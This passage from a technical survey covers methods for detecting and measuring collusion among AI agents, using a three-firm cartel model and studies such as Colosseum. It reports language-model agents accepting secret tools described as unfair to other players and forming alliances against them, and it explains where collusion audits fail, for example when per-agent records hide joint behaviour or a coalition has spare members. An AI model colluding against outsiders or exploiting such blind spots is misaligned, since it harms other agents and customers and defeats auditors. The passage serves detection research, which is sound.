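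$$G_S = \sum_{i\in S}\left[U^i(\pi) - U^i(\rho_S,\pi_{-S})\right], \qquad H_S = \sum_{k\notin S}\left[U^k(\rho_S,\pi_{-S}) - U^k(\pi)\right].$$

The second sum should include people who make no decisions in the game, such as customers. Reporting each outsider's result separately also helps, because one outsider's gain can hide another's loss in the total.

In the three-firm cartel example, the reference policy is to produce the competitive quantity, 1/4. The table shows the effect of each group producing 1/6 instead of 1/4 while the remaining firms stay at 1/6.

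| Group | Gain to the group | Effect on the other firms | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | −0.021 | +0.028 | −0.045 |
| Two firms | 0 | +0.028 | −0.097 |
| All three firms | +0.063 | None left | −0.156 |

A pair in this cartel earns the same whether it holds back or returns to 1/4, so its restraint appears to benefit only the third firm. The gain from restraint shows up only when all three firms are tested together.

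These figures assume that the remaining firms don't react. If those firms follow a grim trigger, a pair that returns to 1/4 sets off a price war, and from then on each member earns 0.0208 less than in the cartel. The formula would then give a positive value for the pair's gain, because $G_S$ also includes the effect of the threat. An auditor can separate this effect from the direct one by running the comparison once with the outsiders' actions fixed and once with their policies free to respond.

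The number of possible coalitions among $n$ agents is

$$2^n - n - 1,$$

which leaves out the empty group and the $n$ single agents. Four agents have 11 possible coalitions and ten have 1,013. Even if none of the ten colluded, testing every coalition at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 51 of them by chance.

Limiting the search to small groups doesn't solve the problem. In a ten-firm version of the quantity market, a coalition needs at least nine members to profit from colluding when its rivals adjust their output. Only 11 of the 1,013 possible coalitions are that large, and a search that starts with pairs and stops when it finds no profitable coalition would miss them all.

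### When the researcher knows who is in the group

*Colosseum* avoids the search by assuming that the auditor knows which agents belong to the coalition. Its agents are language models meant to work as a team to divide software tasks, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospital departments. They exchange messages, and then each chooses an action. The team's reward is the sum of rewards credited to individual agents, so a program can calculate what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently.

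This gives each agent's regret, as in the audits of sellers' prices. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of its members:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{n-|S|}\sum_{k\notin S}\delta_k - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is agent $i$'s regret. A positive advantage means that members came closer than outsiders to the best they could do individually.

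This measure works when colluders grab the best tasks for themselves, but it can fail when they profit by holding back. In the three-firm cartel, each firm could earn 0.028 more by raising its output alone, so each has a regret of 0.028. Under competition, every firm's regret is zero. Regret therefore makes the cartel members look worse off than competing firms, although each earns a third more. The measure adds up what members could gain by acting separately and leaves out what they gain together.

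*Colosseum* gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but about half would show an increase even if the private channel had no effect. The average increase across models was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment didn't detect a change in the agents' behavior. The paper's summary nonetheless concludes that most models have a propensity to collude.

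The agents' messages did show a change. A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored them for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rose by 0.51. Some of this increase may reflect ordinary teamwork in private. In one published example from these runs, an agent tells its partner which task it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicating work.

When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. Even with this prompt, agents sometimes planned to collude but didn't act on the plan, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". Coalitions of Kimi-K2 agents planned together but gained little. Letting them choose before the other agents barely helped, and they didn't take better choices that were available. A plain instruction to maximise the coalition's reward produced a larger advantage than prompts that urged the agents to deceive and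 manipulate.

GPT-4.1 Mini may be an exception to the finding about private channels. It had shown a large effect in the first experiment, so the researchers reran it with 50 random seeds instead of ten. Its advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. This figure probably overstates the effect, because they picked the model for its earlier result.

In the hospital setting, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. If an auditor can test only some of the possible groups, those with a powerful member are a sensible place to start.

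#### Choosing an ally among four agents

Agents may also choose their own allies. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* offers one of four players a secret message channel or secret hints and tells it that the tool is unfair to the others. An agent that accepts picks a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also accepts.

Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when the offer left out the words about unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, and Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. So these two models' refusals depended on how the tools were described as well as on what they did.

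Part of this willingness came from the instructions. Without the line telling agents to maximise their survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of always, though it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models behaved as before.

Which coalitions form depends on whom an agent chooses as a partner and whether that partner accepts, as well as on the agent's own willingness to collude. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints, but it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time and Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance. The same agent could look harmless in one group and collude readily in another, so testing agents separately would not be enough to predict which coalitions will form.

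These models were prompted and were not trained on the games. Only four small models went on to play with the tools, and the hints for the card game told partners not to challenge each other. The experiment shows that agents will accept an alliance against others and follow its rules, but not that training them on their own rewards would lead them to invent one.

### Minimising what any group could gain

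If the payoffs are known, an auditor can calculate how much every possible coalition would gain by changing its behaviour. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, look for the joint behaviour that makes the largest such gain as small as possible. They call it a minimum average-strong equilibrium and define it as the solution to

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{S,\,\hat a_S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[U^i(\hat a_S, a_{-S}) - U^i(a)\right].$$

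For each coalition $S$, the calculation goes through every joint action $\hat a_S$, keeps the outsiders' actions fixed and averages the members' changes in payoff. In this formula, the players can coordinate under $\pi$, for instance by taking turns.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Often, no outcome also prevents groups from gaining by changing strategy together. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who cooperates can gain by defecting, but if both defect, both can gain by switching to cooperation together. Liu and colleagues therefore minimise the incentive to deviate instead of requiring it to be zero, which guarantees that a solution exists.

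Under competition in the three-firm market, no single firm can gain by changing its quantity. Two firms can gain 0.0078 each by making 3/16 each, assuming the third keeps its quantity fixed, and all three can gain 0.0208 each by forming the cartel. Once in the cartel, the three can't gain any more together, but one firm can gain 0.0278 by cheating. If all three firms make the same quantity, the largest average gain available to any group is smallest when each firm makes about 0.211. At that quantity, no group can gain more than 0.006 per member.

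The price in that outcome is 0.37, compared with 0.25 under competition. Minimising what the firms could gain by acting together has moved the market towards the cartel, because firms already in a partial cartel have less to gain from a full one. The method promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. It leaves out customers unless someone adds them to the game and lets them join coalitions, where they could in effect pay the firms to produce more.

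The inner part of the formula is more useful to an auditor than the equilibrium because it identifies the groups with the strongest incentive to coordinate, though an incentive is not evidence that they have done so. Liu and colleagues ran independent learning algorithms in randomly generated games and found that the resulting incentives of this kind were larger in larger games, even counting only single players and pairs.

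#### The cost of the calculation

Liu and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard when the game has many players and a compact description, so no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time. The problem is still NP-hard when only single agents can deviate.

The amount of computation the algorithm needs depends on how the players affect one another. These effects can be drawn as a network that links two players whenever both can influence the same player's payoff. If the network is close to a tree, the algorithm can split the game into small overlapping parts. In a market where every seller affects every other, all the players are linked and the algorithm can't split the game. The main term in the amount of computation is then $A^n$, where $A$ is the number of actions per player and $n$ is the number of players. With 15 possible prices, this term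 is 3,375 for three sellers and about 577 billion for ten.

Averaging over members also assumes that they can share the proceeds. If they can't, the average could be positive even though one member loses, as with the unevenly split cartel discussed earlier. A stricter version defines a coalition's gain as the smallest gain of any member, which is closer to Foxabbott and colleagues' requirement that every colluder benefit. Liu and colleagues prove that computing the corresponding equilibrium is NP-hard even in small games.

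### Joint behaviour that separate records miss

Auditors often keep separate statistics for each agent, such as its average price or how often it takes each action. With three or more agents, these statistics can fail to show that some agents are acting together. *When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives a small example.

Player 1 chooses to stay out or enter. If player 1 enters, players 2 and 3 each choose 0 or 1, and player 1 earns 1 point if their numbers differ. Every other payoff is zero. Suppose the learning algorithm has produced two rounds. Player 1 stays out in both, and players 2 and 3 would both have chosen 0 in the first round and 1 in the second. Entering would have earned player 1 nothing in either round, so player 1 has no regret. The other players have no regret either, because their payoffs are always zero.

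Averaging each player's behaviour separately discards the fact that players 2 and 3 always match. On average, each of them chooses 0 and 1 equally often. If they did this independently, their numbers would differ half the time, and player 1 could earn 1/2 by entering. The average policies are therefore 1/2 away from a Nash equilibrium, although every player's individual regret is zero.

Nobody profits from the matching here, so the example is not collusion. But suppose players 2 and 3 shared a point whenever player 1 entered and the numbers chosen by players 2 and 3 matched. They would earn that point every time player 1 entered, compared with half the time if they chose independently, and player 1 would never win. Each player's own record would still look like fair coin tosses.

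Li and Huang address this by recording the opponents' joint behaviour during training as well as each player's average behaviour. From these records they calculate an upper limit on how much any one player could gain by changing its policy. The method works for any number of players, but the game must be small enough to list every possible ending. It checks only for gains by single players, so it would not identify a coalition. The practical lesson for estimating coalitions is to log what all the agents did in each round.

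### Designing games that reveal the groups

An auditor could put the agents in games designed to make allies behave differently from non-allies, instead of studying their usual market. *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (Xu, Ling and Fang, 2024) assumes that each agent belongs to one fixed group and that its members maximise the sum of their payoffs.

The basic test uses the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0 from earlier. The auditor proposes that both players defect, then checks whether either one deviates. Strangers have no reason to, since cooperating alone would cut a player's payoff from 1 to 0, but allies would both switch to cooperation and raise their total from 2 to 6.

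Testing every pair of $n$ agents takes $n(n-1)/2$ games. Xu and colleagues reduce the number by having one agent play the dilemma with many others at once and adding up its payoffs. If anyone departs from defection, the agent has at least one ally among them. The auditor then splits the others in half and repeats the test until it finds the ally. This takes at most

$$n\log_2 n + 3n$$

games. The guarantee is better than testing every pair only from about 15 agents upwards. For ten agents the limit is 63 games, while testing every pair takes 45. For a hundred agents the figures are 964 and 4,950.

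Testing pairs failed in the three-firm market, but it works in the prisoner's dilemma the auditor chose, because two allies in that game can profit without anyone else's help.

Xu and colleagues also adapt the method to auctions where the auctioneer can set a different minimum price for each bidder. Suppose one bidder values an item at 10 and the next highest value is 6. The auctioneer sets a minimum of 10 for everyone except a test group, whose minimum is 6. If the top bidder has an ally in the test group, the ally can buy the item for 6 and pass it on, which earns the two of them 4. Without such an ally, nobody can gain by bidding untruthfully. The auctioneer must know what the item is worth to each bidder before setting the minimums.

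The main difficulty with applying this method to language models is its assumption that allies try to maximize their combined payoff. Three sellers that have learned to keep prices high in one market may not do this in an unfamiliar game, so the test could miss their alliance. It could also find alliances that don't exist. Some language models cooperate with strangers in the prisoner's dilemma, and the test would classify two such models as allies. An auditor could check for this by first pairing each agent with partners it has never met. The method also assumes that groups stay the same throughout the tests, which rules out arrangements like that of the firms that take turns.

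### Dividing credit among agents that share a goal

Researchers who train cooperating agents have to work out how much each agent or group contributed to the team's result. *CORA* (Ji, Xu and Wang, 2025) estimates this for coalitions. Each agent has a baseline action, usually the one its policy ranks highest, and a new action it tries during training. A value network predicts the team's reward if the agents in coalition $C$ use their new actions and all other agents use their baseline actions. The coalition's advantage, $A(C)$, is that prediction minus a baseline value.

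The method then gives each agent its own credit $A_i$. The credits must add up to the advantage of the actions that the whole team took, and each coalition should receive nearly as much as it could have achieved without the others' new actions:

$$\sum_{i\in C}A_i \ge A(C) - \epsilon.$$

In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the advantage is 5 if only agent 1 tries its new action, and −5 if agent 2 tries its own, whether or not agent 1 does too. When both try their new actions, giving each agent the team's advantage of −5 would discourage agent 1 from a good action because agent 2 took a bad one. Minimizing the shortfall $\epsilon$ instead gives agent 1 a credit of +2.5 and agent 2 a credit of −7.5, which encourages agent 1's good action and discourages agent 2's bad one.

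But the published formula also penalises differences between the agents' credits. It minimises $\epsilon$ plus the sum of squared distances from an equal split, and in this example the second term dominates. The solution is −2.25 for agent 1 and −2.75 for agent 2, so training would still discourage the good action. This suggests that the weight on equal credit needs tuning. The method still learned faster than its competitors in most of the tests, which used small matrix games and simulated robots.

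To avoid evaluating every coalition, Ji and colleagues draw a random sample. They prove that the sample needed to satisfy all but a share $\delta$ of the constraints grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but it also grows with $1/\delta^2$. When $\delta = 0.01$, $1/\delta^2$ is 10,000, already more than the 1,013 coalitions that ten agents can form. A guarantee about most coalitions is also of limited use to an auditor, because the only harmful coalition could be among those it leaves out.

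CORA's value network predicts one reward that all the agents share, so it cannot show that one group gained what another lost. Using CORA with rivals would therefore require a different network. One that predicted each agent's payoff and the customers' surplus separately would supply the numbers for $G_S$ and $H_S$.

#### Removing an agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, do train language models, though only two at a time. One model, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning about a mathematics problem, and the other, the Solver, gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward that the Solver gets by working alone:

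$$\Delta_i = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{without } i}.$$

The four pairs of models trained with GRPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher on the main test with this credit than with a shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed, and one pair's accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 57.5% to 45%.

Li and colleagues argue that the method discourages free-riding because a Thinker that adds nothing gets zero credit. They also prove that, under their assumptions, subtracting the Solver's solo reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, as is also true of SEPO's penalties from separate games. So before the rewards are adjusted any further, the subtraction can reduce noise but can't change what the Thinker is learning to do.

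Removing an agent can also be the wrong comparison for rivals, because it mostly measures the effect of having one fewer seller. If one firm leaves the three-firm cartel and the others keep producing 1/6 each, the price rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and each remaining firm earns 0.111 instead of 0.083. By this measure, each member appears to harm its partners. Replacing the firm with a competitor that produces 1/4 does measure collusion. The partners' profits then fall from 0.083 to 0.069 each, so the firm's restraint was helping them.

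### From measuring groups to training against them

Each of these methods solves part of the problem. *Colosseum* requires the group's members to be specified in advance, Xu and colleagues' method works only in special games, and the two credit methods require a shared reward. An estimator used in training rival agents would have to identify the group while the agents are still learning and changing partners.

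Reading the agents' internal activations may help narrow down the candidate groups, but a link between two agents' activations doesn't measure what those agents gain or what outsiders lose.

A first step that takes less computation would be to switch one agent at a time to its reference policy and record the effect on all agents. For example, when firms 1 and 2 collude and firm 3 adjusts, they produce 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The table shows how each firm's departure from its reference output of 1/4 changes all three profits.

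| Departure by | Effect on firm 1 | Effect on firm 2 | Effect on firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | −0.007 | +0.014 | +0.028 |
| Firm 2 | +0.014 | −0.007 | +0.028 |
| Firm 3 | −0.014 | −0.014 | +0.007 |

Firms 1 and 2 each give up some profit and help the other. Firm 3 benefits from both but does nothing for them. The auditor can identify the pair from this pattern even though the two firms lose money by colluding, and would need only ten such comparisons for ten agents. The auditor could then test the suspected group as a whole.

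This shortcut fails when a group has more members than it needs. Suppose three agents review a piece of work, two approvals are enough to pass it, and all three approve bad work. If one is replaced with an honest reviewer, the other two still pass the work, so each agent appears harmless when tested alone. The problem shows up only when at least two are replaced, so some random tests of larger groups would still be necessary.

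#### Choosing the reference policy

In the three-firm market, the competitive quantity is an obvious reference. In a market without a known formula, a developer could train a reference agent to maximise only its current profit, or train agents in separate runs so that they have no history together. Neither kind of agent is certain to behave competitively, since some sellers that consider only current profit also settle on high prices. An earlier version of the same model is a riskier reference, because it may have overpriced too.

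The developer must also decide whether outsiders adjust when a group changes its behaviour. Keeping their actions fixed takes little compute. Letting them adjust is more realistic over a long period, but may require retraining them for every group tested. As a compromise, the developer can test many groups with outsiders fixed and retrain the outsiders only for the few groups that look suspicious. If a group gains in one case and loses in the other, as the pair of firms does, the developer should report both figures.

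#### Noise and credit

Gains that matter can be small compared with the ordinary variation in profit between games. Suppose a firm's profit varies between games with a standard deviation of 0.05. To measure the full cartel's gain of 0.0208 per firm with a standard error one third that size, the auditor would need about 100 games with the group's usual policies and 100 with the reference policies. To measure the pair's gain or loss of 0.0069 with the same relative precision, the auditor would need about 930 of each. Running both versions from the same random seed would reduce these numbers, as it does in Piche and colleagues' training method.

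Even with a reliable estimate, a penalty in GRPO changes the right behaviour only if the harm varies with the actions that receive the credit. For a member of the suspected group, the run with reference policies is only a baseline, because it doesn't contain that member's sampled actions. The useful signal comes from the customers' losses in the original run. The estimator determines which agents to penalise for those losses, and when.

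A developer could skip identifying the group and instead give every firm a share of the customers' surplus as part of its reward. In the three-firm market, a share of 2/9 each would make a perfect cartel produce 0.75, the competitive total. But if the firms were already competing, the same shares would raise total output to 0.90 and lower the price to 0.10. Identifying the group is worthwhile if it lets the developer correct the cartel without distorting ordinary competition.

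#### A test with known answers

An evaluator could use the three-firm market to test whether an estimator can identify which groups of firms gain at others' expense. The evaluator would script the firms' quantities, add random changes in demand, and hide which firms are working together. The estimator would have only the record of play and the ability to rerun the market with some firms switched to reference policies.

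| Case | Quantities | Correct finding |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1/4 each | No group |
| Colluding pair | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 | Firms 1 and 2 hold back together, lose money if firm 3 adjusts, and harm customers |
| Full cartel | 1/6 each | All three gain and customers lose |
| Taking turns | Two make 1/6 and one makes 1/3, in rotation | All three gain over a full cycle and customers lose |
| Costly production | 1/6 each, with a cost of 1/3 per unit | No group |

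The last case tests for false findings of collusion. When each unit costs 1/3 to make, competing firms produce 1/6 each, the same as each member of a cartel with no production costs. An estimator based only on low output could not tell them apart.

The evaluator could then replace the scripts with language models and use the estimates as penalties during training. Total output should rise from 0.50 to about 0.75 when the firms start as a full cartel, stay at 0.75 in the competitive case, and stay at 0.50 when production is costly. The evaluator should also train the firms on their own profits alone, and separately with the fixed 2/9 share of customers' surplus. If profit-only training also breaks up the cartel, the breakup can't be attributed to the penalty. If the fixed share works as well as the penalty in all three cases, estimating the groups is unnecessary.
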